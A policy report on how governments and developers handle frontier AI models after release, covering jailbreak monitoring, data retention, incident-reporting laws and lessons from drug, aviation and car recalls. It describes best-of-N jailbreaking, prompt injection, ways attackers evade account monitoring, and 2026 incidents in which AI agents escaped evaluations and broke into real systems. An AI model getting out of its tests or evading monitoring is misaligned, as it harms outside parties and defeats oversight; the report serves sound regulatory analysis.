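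Even with the same evidence, developers tend to act too slowly and officials too quickly. Commey's model includes a developer that counts its own profits but only part of the harm its product does to others. If it counts 10% of that harm, and suspension costs it the full $20 million a day, it will prefer to wait until q reaches 20%, although suspension is better for society once q exceeds 2%. An official may have the opposite bias, because the public will blame the government for an attack but may hardly notice what customers lose in a shutdown. An official who counts only a tenth of the cost of suspension will want to suspend the model once q reaches 0.2%. Anthropic and the White House could therefore have disagreed on June 12 even if both were sincere.

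Treating rivals unevenly makes these incentives worse. CyberScoop reports that the June order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, although it had a similar ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. When only one model goes offline, customers and attackers can both move to a competitor, so competitors have a reason to report each other's jailbreaks and exaggerate them. Moussouris argues that the order also pressured every American developer to block too much, to avoid being singled out.

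O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a company that withdrew a model for safety reasons could lose business to less careful rivals. They suggested a shared fund, like the mutual insurance clubs that shipowners use, to cover some of a developer's losses when it has to pull a model. They also advised making exceptions in contracts that promise a minimum level of service, so that developers don't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model. A government could help by applying one published standard to every model with similar capabilities.

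### When the weights are public

Most of these responses require control over the model, so O'Brien and colleagues limited their framework to hosted models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but its built-in safeguards may still deter some misuse. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove these safeguards but that some opportunists won't bother.

Other companies can still restrict some access to the model. Websites can stop offering it for download. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale AI use runs on rented cloud computers, whose owners could look for dangerous uses and cut them off. Cloud monitoring wouldn't affect someone running the model on their own machines, and searching customers' work for misuse would raise serious privacy concerns.

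When a model cannot be withdrawn, defenders have to protect the things that attackers might target. Software companies can patch the flaws the model is likely to find, infrastructure operators can watch for its methods, and laboratories that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences. These measures take longer than switching off a hosted model and depend on many organisations acting. GLM-5.2 could not be withdrawn either, so no developer or government could have taken it away from Hugging Face's staff during their investigation.

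## Monitoring and reporting duties after release

For a hosted model, most of the evidence about a jailbreak is on computers that the developer or its customers control. Governments rarely see it unless a company shares it, and the laws that require developers to report mostly apply only after someone has been harmed. In most cases, a developer can therefore confirm a serious jailbreak on a public model and fix it quietly without having to file an incident report with any government.

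### What a developer can observe

Blocked requests are the easiest thing to count. A sudden rise may mean someone is attacking the model, or just that a security firm has signed up. The count also leaves out the dangerous requests that got through. To find those, the developer has to attack its own model, rely on outsiders to report jailbreaks, or compare many requests with one another.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives an example of an attack that can be detected only by comparing requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a hypothetical 1% chance of success, 300 of them have about a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. A system that judges each request separately will block nearly all of them but miss the few that succeed, while one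 that compares requests could notice the repetition after a few dozen.

The developer can then act against the account. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that accounts reaching a set level of risk may get a closer automated review, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can respond with stricter blocking, limits on biology or hacking help, or a ban. Companies that build products on its models can attach a user identifier to each request, so OpenAI can cut off one user without cutting off the whole company.

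Attackers can get around this by using several accounts or someone else's. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company saw in 2026 involved credentials stolen from businesses, which are hard to spot without watching traffic over time.

### The 30-day rule and its critics

Anthropic requires that conversations with its most capable models be kept for 30 days. This rule affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing (called "zero data retention"), but not people using its consumer apps, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Anthropic's staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days unless the law requires it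 to keep them.

The 30-day retention period also limits how far back staff can search when someone reports a new jailbreak. A patient attacker can spread the work over several months, and some harm comes to light only after the relevant conversations have been deleted.

Many businesses objected. Banks, hospitals and law firms work under rules about who may see their information, and if another company stores it, they may have to notify every client and rewrite contracts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* names Microsoft among the companies that reacted to the rule. Anthropic had acknowledged in its June 12 statement that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

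A competitor, OpenAI, soon offered an alternative. It believes it can safely serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Under the method described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across the conversations and send OpenAI the category and severity of any alert, but not the text.

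Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in September, after consulting more than 100 customers. Businesses can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and pay their cloud provider for the storage. Anthropic's automated systems still search the data, but they send alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate.

CX Today's headline goes too far, because Anthropic has kept the 30-day retention minimum as its default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.2, designated in November, under that minimum. Eligible customers can have zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system is ready. OpenAI's *Your data* also reserves the company's right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

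Both new systems should work well when a thief is using a bank's AI account, since the bank wants to catch the thief as much as the developer does. They are weaker when the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's system then sends its alerts to the attacker, although Anthropic can still use its real-time classifiers and close the account. Both systems also make it harder to fix vulnerabilities. To train a classifier against a new jailbreak, a developer needs at least one example of it, and if its staff can't read the conversation, they have to ask the customer for a copy. Depending on the customer in this way is acceptable with a large bank but riskier with a customer the developer barely knows.

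### Testing that continues after release

OpenAI says it will keep running automated red-teaming for as long as GPT-5.6 is in use, and that outside testers, including UK AISI, will continue their work. It also promises to reproduce each reported jailbreak, fix it and test the fix. In August it added results from GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. GPT-Red is particularly good at prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads while working.

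A large developer can afford to continue these tests. At an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour, the 700,000 chip-hours OpenAI used to look for universal jailbreaks before launch would have cost about $1 million. The larger burden may fall on customers if each discovery leads to stricter blocking. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they hinder harmless users. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many jailbreaks its tests have found since launch.

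Monitoring real traffic can also show whether a developer's forecasts were right. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI had it write new replies to a sample of past GPT-5.5 conversations, and predicted that about 8.6 replies in every 100,000 would break its harassment policy. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method. A sample of ordinary conversations is a poor way to predict jailbreaks, though, because determined attackers are rare and change their behaviour when an attempt fails.

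### Three laws on reporting incidents

California's SB 53 has required developers to report certain incidents since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, a group that includes the leading frontier models.

The text of the California act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, repeats them almost word for word. One kind depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which has almost the same definition as in the FRONTIER Act, including the thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

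The EU AI Act sets the monitoring and reporting duties, and a code of practice supplies the detail. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may follow the code or show another way that they comply with the Act. The deadlines are in the code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.

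| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury caused by tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or by loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | January 1, 2026 |
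| New York RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, as in California | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | An incident that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2, 2026 |
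| EU code of practice (optional) | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | Published July 2025 |

The code allows more time to report a death than a power cut, presumably because an attack on infrastructure may still be spreading, so authorities need to hear about it sooner.

New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and the period can also start earlier. California's period begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company might put off deciding that an event qualifies. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the period can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*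 (2026) that the final amendment, signed on March 27, brought key definitions closer to California's but kept the 72-hour deadline.

The first European report can be incomplete. A developer following the code sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. A developer that deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days may be unable to report what the user typed if the harm surfaces two months after the conversation. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission is aware that such evidence disappears quickly and expects developers to track relevant information before an incident occurs. It also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

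The American penalties are small relative to these companies' revenue. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. Both states keep the reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous annual summaries, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028.

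### A universal jailbreak with no known victims

Suppose a developer confirms that one technique gets its public model to help with nearly everything it is supposed to refuse, including hacking and biological weapons. Nobody has stolen the weights, the logs show no misuse, and nobody has reported any harm.

The developer would not have to report this in California. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident cover only harm that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, whereas in a jailbreak a user manipulates the model. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. A developer that expected an attack within hours would have good reason to call the police, but SB 53 would not require it to. The same will be true in New York from January.

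This is not a serious incident under the EU Act either. Under the code, it would be a "near miss", which is when a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers include data on near misses when they report a related incident, but don't have to file an incident report for a near miss alone.

The code may still require the developer to alert the AI Office through an updated risk report, although this is a slow way to do it. Developers that follow the code give the office a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable, and they must update the report if that explanation no longer holds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company complies with the code, says OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might fail. A universal jailbreak could well be one of them, since the justification for releasing a dangerous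 model depends on its safeguards.

The answers change if someone uses the jailbreak.

| Rule | No known harm | A criminal uses it for a serious break-in at one company | It provides expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No report | Probably no report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if further deaths are imminent |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No report | Probably no report | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if further deaths are imminent |
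| EU AI Act | No incident report | Report if it leads to one of the listed harms | Report without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | No incident report, but perhaps an updated risk report | Report within 5 days | Report within 10 days |

The American definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight or has escaped someone's control. If a criminal supervised a jailbroken model throughout an attack that did $2 billion of damage, the developer could therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

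Requiring developers to report every jailbreak would have drawbacks. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, so an office that received every report would struggle to pick out the urgent ones, and each report would create another copy of a dangerous technique. But a report that arrives after 60 deaths is too late to serve as a warning, and aviation authorities already collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It could cover only universal jailbreaks that work on a public model and remain unfixed after a few days, and let the developer leave out the method.

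For now, the closest thing to such a duty in the United States is Anthropic's promise to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, which does not bind other developers.

### When AI agents left their tests

In the summer of 2026, the public learned of several incidents in which AI agents had accessed outside systems during testing. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic later said it planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

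UK AISI's own incident has the clearest timeline. The institute began a hacking evaluation on July 25 with internet access deliberately switched on. On July 28 it noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and it contained the activity within about an hour. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no resulting harm. It had not designed its monitoring to watch the evaluation in real time, which helps explain why detection took three days.

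OpenAI (2026) writes that UK AISI told the company about the incident on August 3, six days after detecting it. OpenAI published its account the next day, with a link to the institute's own. The same account covers a second incident, at the security firm Irregular, where a configuration error connected a test to the internet and a model broke into a real website whose name matched the test's fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29, six days before OpenAI published the account. OpenAI doesn't give the date of the test, so outsiders can't work out how long the error went unnoticed.

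These delays are shorter than the 15 days California allows, but the law probably did little to shorten them. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, so only the provision on models that deceive their developers could have applied in California. UK AISI described some behaviour as potentially deceptive, but the known targets were outsiders rather than the developers. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to meeting the provision, because the models had escaped from OpenAI's own test environment. Whether it qualified would depend on how they got out and how much it added to catastrophic risk. If OpenAI filed a report, the public has no right to see it.

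The European code fits these events better because it covers a model's whole life and specifically mentions cyberattacks. If the break-in at the website was a serious breach, OpenAI had until August 3 to report it, one day after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI reported it.

Under each of these laws, the deadline depends on what the developer knows, and none of them requires an outside tester to tell the developer anything. If New York's rule had applied to the UK AISI incident, OpenAI's 72 hours would have started no earlier than August 3, no matter how long the institute had waited. Contracts between developers and testers could add a duty to notify the developer. In August OpenAI said it would work on clearer procedures for notifying others about incidents.

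Developers are also the first to judge whether an incident is reportable. OpenAI's framework sensibly has staff investigate, contain the problem and then check which laws apply, but outsiders see only the incidents the company decides to disclose. California provides a partial check by giving employees a separate way to report, and both states accept reports from the public. State officials must review developers' reports but can ignore reports from anyone else.

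### The White House Accord

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The White House said on December 3, according to Reuters, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

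The auditors are therefore due to be hired a month before there is a common standard to audit against. Until then, they could check whether each company follows its own safety framework, which California law requires large developers to publish and obey. These checks would be useful, but their findings would not be comparable across companies, because each company wrote its own framework.

The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor breaks no law, and the accord gives no agency the power to fine the company or withdraw its model. The companies hire their own auditors, who may be reluctant to offend a client. It is unclear whether the auditors will have to report serious problems to the government or publish any of their findings.

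Developers would face more legal risk for lying about the commitments than for breaking them. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, the RAISE Act will do the same, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead consumers. A developer could also make a commitment enforceable by writing it into its published framework, because state law would then require the developer to comply with it. The accord is not known to require developers to do this.

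### Retesting released models

No government appears to retest released models on a fixed schedule. CAISI's agreements allow testing after release, and OpenAI has promised UK AISI further access to GPT-5.6, but the testers and developers decide when to test. The European Commission can order an evaluation when it has grounds to. Laws in California and New York require large developers to review their safety frameworks every year, but neither law provides for the state to test the models.

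A schedule would help because safeguards and attack techniques keep changing after the first test. Suppose a government tested a model every 90 days and an update weakened its safeguards at a random point between tests. The next test would come 45 days later on average, and more than 30 days later in two cases out of three. In those cases, a developer that deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days would already have started deleting those from the period when the model was exposed. Testing after each significant change to the safeguards would catch such problems sooner, but developers would have to tell the testers about each change. Anthropic has made a similar promise to the US government, agreeing to share each new safeguard for independent testing.

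## How medicine, aviation and car regulators act on defects found after approval

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and cars have long dealt with products that passed their tests and then hurt people. They use post-market surveillance, which means systematically collecting and reviewing evidence about a product after it goes on sale, with the power to act on that evidence. Governments have parts of such a system for frontier models, such as California's incident reports and the European Commission's power to recall a model, but no government yet has a routine process for moving from a report to an order and then returning the model to normal use.

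In American law, each industry's routine has the same five steps.

| Step | Medicines | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to market | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each drug | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each design | The maker certifies its own cars |
| Signals | Reports from makers, doctors and patients; health records | Failure reports, crash investigations, confidential reports from crews | Complaints, crash reports, makers' data |
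| Trigger | Risks that outweigh the benefits | An unsafe condition likely to affect other aircraft of the same design | A defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk |
| Order | New warnings, limits on use, withdrawal of approval | Inspection, repair, operating limits, grounding | Recall with a free remedy |
| Return | FDA agreement, often with new limits | Completion of the repairs the FAA specified | Installation of the remedy |

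### Drugs and medical devices

Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must convince the FDA, usually with clinical trials, that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves, need a similar full approval. For most other devices that need review, the maker only has to show, often without a clinical trial, that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA calls this "clearance".

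Similarity to an older device is weak evidence of safety. DePuy sold a version of its ASR artificial hip in the United States on the basis of such similarity, then recalled the whole range in 2010 because too many of the hips were failing early. By then, surgeons around the world had implanted about 93,000 of them.

Once a drug is on sale, its maker has 15 days to report any serious side effect that the label doesn't mention. Device makers have 30 days to report a death or serious injury, or five working days if they need to act quickly to protect the public. Hospitals have 10 working days to report a death that a device may have caused. Doctors and patients can report problems but don't have to.

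The 30-day rule also covers a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. California's SB 53 has no equivalent rule for a jailbreak with no known victims.

The FDA can order a drug maker to run another study or change the label, and can order the makers of some devices to monitor what happens to patients. It sorts recalls into three classes. Class I products have a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II products may cause temporary or reversible harm, or have a remote chance of causing serious harm. Class III products are unlikely to harm anyone. Companies start most recalls themselves. The FDA can order a device recall, but for most drugs it has to persuade the maker to recall the product or begin withdrawing approval, in which case the maker can ask for a hearing. The health secretary can suspend approval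 at once if a drug is an imminent hazard, but seems to have done so only once, in 1977, for the diabetes drug phenformin.

Since December 2022, the FDA has also been able to approve a device maker's planned changes in advance. The maker describes the changes, how it will test them and the limits it will stay within. It can then make those changes without another application, which is useful for software that learns from new data.

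### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's arthritis painkiller, in May 1999. Merck's main claim was that it caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. Six months later, the panel monitoring a Merck trial called VIGOR gave the first serious warning. According to *Don't sell out safety*, 79 patients taking Vioxx had died or developed serious heart problems, compared with 41 taking naproxen, an older drug.

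*Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that VIGOR enrolled 8,076 patients and that Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach problems. But 0.5% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. That is about 20 patients compared with 4. If the two drugs were equally safe for the heart, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 650 trials.

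Merck gave the VIGOR trial's results to the FDA in June 2000. The trial compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The VIGOR paper favoured the second explanation. But naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks to explain the whole difference, far more than aspirin prevents.

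*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes how the FDA prepared two reports on the problem in February 2001, and how scientists urged it to request another safety trial. The FDA did not request one. Merck added a warning to the label in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA had received the VIGOR results.

The APPROVe trial compared Vioxx with a placebo to test whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. After 18 months of treatment, patients taking Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than those taking the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004, without an order from the FDA.

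Estimates of the harm Vioxx did differ widely, because nobody can tell which individual heart attacks it caused. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* applies the rate from the APPROVe trial, 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, to more than 80 million users and estimates a possible 1.3 million extra cases. That is probably too high, since many people took Vioxx for only a few weeks. *Don't sell out safety* estimates more than 60,000 deaths.

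Doctors' reports were unlikely to establish whether the painkiller caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient has one has little reason to suspect the drug. *Early Identification* cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported.

FDA officials disagreed publicly about what had gone wrong with Vioxx. At a Senate hearing in November 2004, Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the office that approves new drugs, called the agency's drug review a gold standard. David Graham, a scientist in its drug safety office, testified that the officials who approve a drug also decide whether to act against it later, and are reluctant to admit a mistake (Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). The next February, an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 to let the drug return to the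 market, but Merck never brought it back.

In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes that it had previously had to negotiate, and to require special programmes to control the use of risky drugs. Congress also told it to build a national system for finding risks in health care data, and *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* reports that the FDA launched its Sentinel Initiative for this purpose in 2008. With such data, the FDA can compare people who took a drug with similar people who didn't, instead of waiting for a doctor to suspect a problem.

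### What would carry over from drugs to AI models

*Beyond Training* draws three lessons for AI regulators from drug safety surveillance. Regulators should monitor the system as people use it, not the version that passed a test at release. They should collect reports themselves, because the company running a system may be misusing it. They also need a way to pick out rare but severe problems from many reports.

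The FDA's malfunction rule would be easy to adapt. A developer would report a serious jailbreak because of the harm it could cause, without waiting for someone to be hurt. Approving changes in advance would also suit hosted models. A developer could agree with government testers that it may retrain a classifier against a new jailbreak without asking again, as long as the new version resists a fixed set of attacks and blocks no more than an agreed share of harmless requests. Anthropic had no such agreement and spent more than two weeks in June negotiating the return of Fable 5 while it prepared a repair of this kind. Advance approval couldn't sensibly cover a more capable underlying model, though.

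Clearing a new model because it resembles an old one would be a mistake. Abilities can jump from one version to the next, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on UK AISI's hardest cyber range.

Drug surveillance statistics are much harder to copy for AI models. Insurers and hospitals record who received a drug, so the FDA can estimate how many people the drug has put at risk. No government has a comparable count for a model. Developers know how many requests they answer but not how many come from people attempting a jailbreak, and nobody can count the users of an open-weight model. The victim of a computer break-in rarely knows which model the attacker used, if any, just as a doctor can't tell whether Vioxx caused a particular patient's heart attack.

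People also misuse models deliberately, so a public warning that describes a jailbreak can teach more people to use it, whereas a warning about a side effect doesn't make a drug more toxic. An AI regulator would therefore often have to tell developers before the public.

Waiting for harm to appear can also take too long. The risk in the APPROVe trial took 18 months to appear, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5. The pattern in the VIGOR trial emerged only after 24 heart attacks. Regulators can't wait for a pattern of biological attacks, because a single one could be a catastrophe.

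Even the FDA has been slow to apply surveillance to AI products. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of the AI health care tools registered with the agency had a plan for surveillance after release. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, they argue that regular statistical tests should replace checks that are often manual and sporadic.

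### Aircraft certification and no-blame reporting

Before an airline can fly a new kind of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show the FAA that the design meets federal safety standards. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate. When a manufacturer modifies an existing design, it can usually amend the design's existing certificate and concentrate on the parts that have changed. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017, as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967.

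The FAA authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, because it lacks the staff and often the specialist knowledge to do it all itself. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) therefore overstates the independence of aviation certification when it cites aviation as an industry that requires independent certification instead of accepting manufacturers' word for safety. Government AI testers similarly depend on developers for access to models and for the configuration they test.

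A manufacturer generally has 24 hours to tell the FAA after it determines that certain dangerous failures have occurred. Airlines have 96 hours to report a longer list of faults. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes separately. It can only recommend changes, but unlike the FDA office that Graham criticised, it has no approvals of its own to defend.

Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. To encourage frank reports, the FAA usually does not fine people or suspend their licences if they break a rule unintentionally and report it within 10 days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify.

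The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. A directive can require inspections, repairs or operating limits, or ground the aircraft, and an airline that ignores it breaks the law. The FAA normally asks for public comment first, but in an emergency it can put a directive into effect immediately.

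### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manual did not explain the system.

Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive ordering airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In an analysis in early December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. A congressional committee made the analysis public a year later.

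Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, 132 days after the Lion Air flight, killing 157 people. A false sensor reading had activated MCAS again. The pilots followed part of the recommended procedure, including cutting power to the motor MCAS was using, but could not recover. China grounded the MAX on March 11 and the European Union did so on March 12. The FAA still said on March 12 that it had no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the aircraft the next day, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that pointed to a link between the two flights.

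The MAX returned to service in the United States under a directive of November 18, 2020, about 20 months after it was grounded. Airlines had to install software that compares readings from two sensors and limits how often MCAS can activate, rearrange some wiring, and test-fly each aircraft. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. European regulators cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it in January 2023.

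The delay in grounding the 737 MAX led to 157 deaths. By January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, and a year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. Boeing would have had to rewrite that software anyway, so grounding the plane in November 2018 would probably have brought much of the expense forward without adding much to it.

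The FAA's first directive was a partial measure, which is often a sensible response to a jailbreak too. But it depended on frightened pilots recognising the problem and carrying out a procedure within seconds, and the FAA knew too little about how reliably they would do this until the second crash. A developer that relies on a partial limit can do better by having red-teamers attack the limited model the same day.

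Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and by tightening the FAA's control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf.

### Applying aviation's methods to AI

The FAA's trigger for action suits frontier models better than the FDA's statistics do, because the FAA can act on what is likely to happen to other aircraft. A single crash was enough to justify its first directive. A similar rule for AI could apply to every model vulnerable to the same jailbreak, whereas the June order named only Anthropic's two models. The FAA's November 2020 directive also listed exactly what airlines had to do before flying again, while Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter gave Anthropic no such list.

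A hosted model's logs are something like a flight recorder. Crash investigators can recover a recorder themselves, but people investigating an AI incident would have to ask the developer or its customers for the logs.

Several authors want to model AI incident reporting on aviation's system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, recommends a system for reporting harmful AI events and cites research on voluntary reporting in aviation. Two public databases already collect AI incidents, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that nobody has to contribute to them and that their records are hard to combine.

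No-blame reporting would work for a developer's engineers, who may notice that they misconfigured a classifier, or for testers like those at UK AISI whose agents got out of an evaluation. It would not cover most people who find jailbreaks, because NASA's system protects pilots whose violations were accidental, and someone who jailbreaks a model has usually broken its terms of use on purpose. A researcher who does this in good faith would need a separate safe harbour, a rule that shields people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Such a rule is hard to draft because a criminal could try to claim its protection by reporting a jailbreak after using it.

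The FAA could estimate future crashes because it knew roughly how many MAX aircraft airlines would fly, and how often. Sensor faults also don't adapt to a software repair. Anyone making a similar forecast for a jailbreak would have to guess how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and how they would respond to the repair.

### Cars and the makers who certify them

Car makers in the United States don't need the government's approval to sell a new model. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check later. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. The same day, NHTSA began examining how Tesla had certified it, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). American AI developers don't need approval to release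 frontier models either, but they have no detailed federal safety standards to certify against.

NHTSA receives complaints from drivers and regular data from manufacturers on deaths, injuries and warranty claims. Since 2021 it has also required reports of certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. A manufacturer that decides it has found a safety defect has five working days to tell the agency. If the manufacturer doesn't act, NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation, upgrade it to a deeper engineering analysis and then ask for a recall. It can order a recall after giving the manufacturer a chance to respond, but manufacturers usually agree to one before that.

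### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2017 without taking action, according to The Star's *Tesla recalling 2 million US vehicles over Autopilot safeguards* (2023). It opened another in August 2021, after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and reviewed 956 crashes.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of these were fatal. Investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before the crash in 109 cases, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road, and that its name encouraged them to trust it too much.

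The agency did this without knowing how often Autopilot crashed. Tesla generally received crash data only when an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Investigators found the defect by studying individual crashes closely. AI regulators could do the same with jailbreaks, since a well-documented case can reveal a weakness even if the total number of jailbreaks is unknown.

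On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, every car it had built for the US market with Autopilot. The remedy, a software update, enlarged some warnings, monitored drivers more strictly, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver ignored the warnings too often. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 90% of the cars had received the update by the first quarterly report and almost 99% by the end of 2025. Recalls that require a visit to a dealer rarely reach such high completion rates.

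Those figures count installations and don't cover crashes. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation it had begun in 2021 and opened another into whether the remedy worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). When its testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the updated software began its warnings. A feature meant to stop drivers from accidentally switching off the steering without noticing was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers who had turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving.

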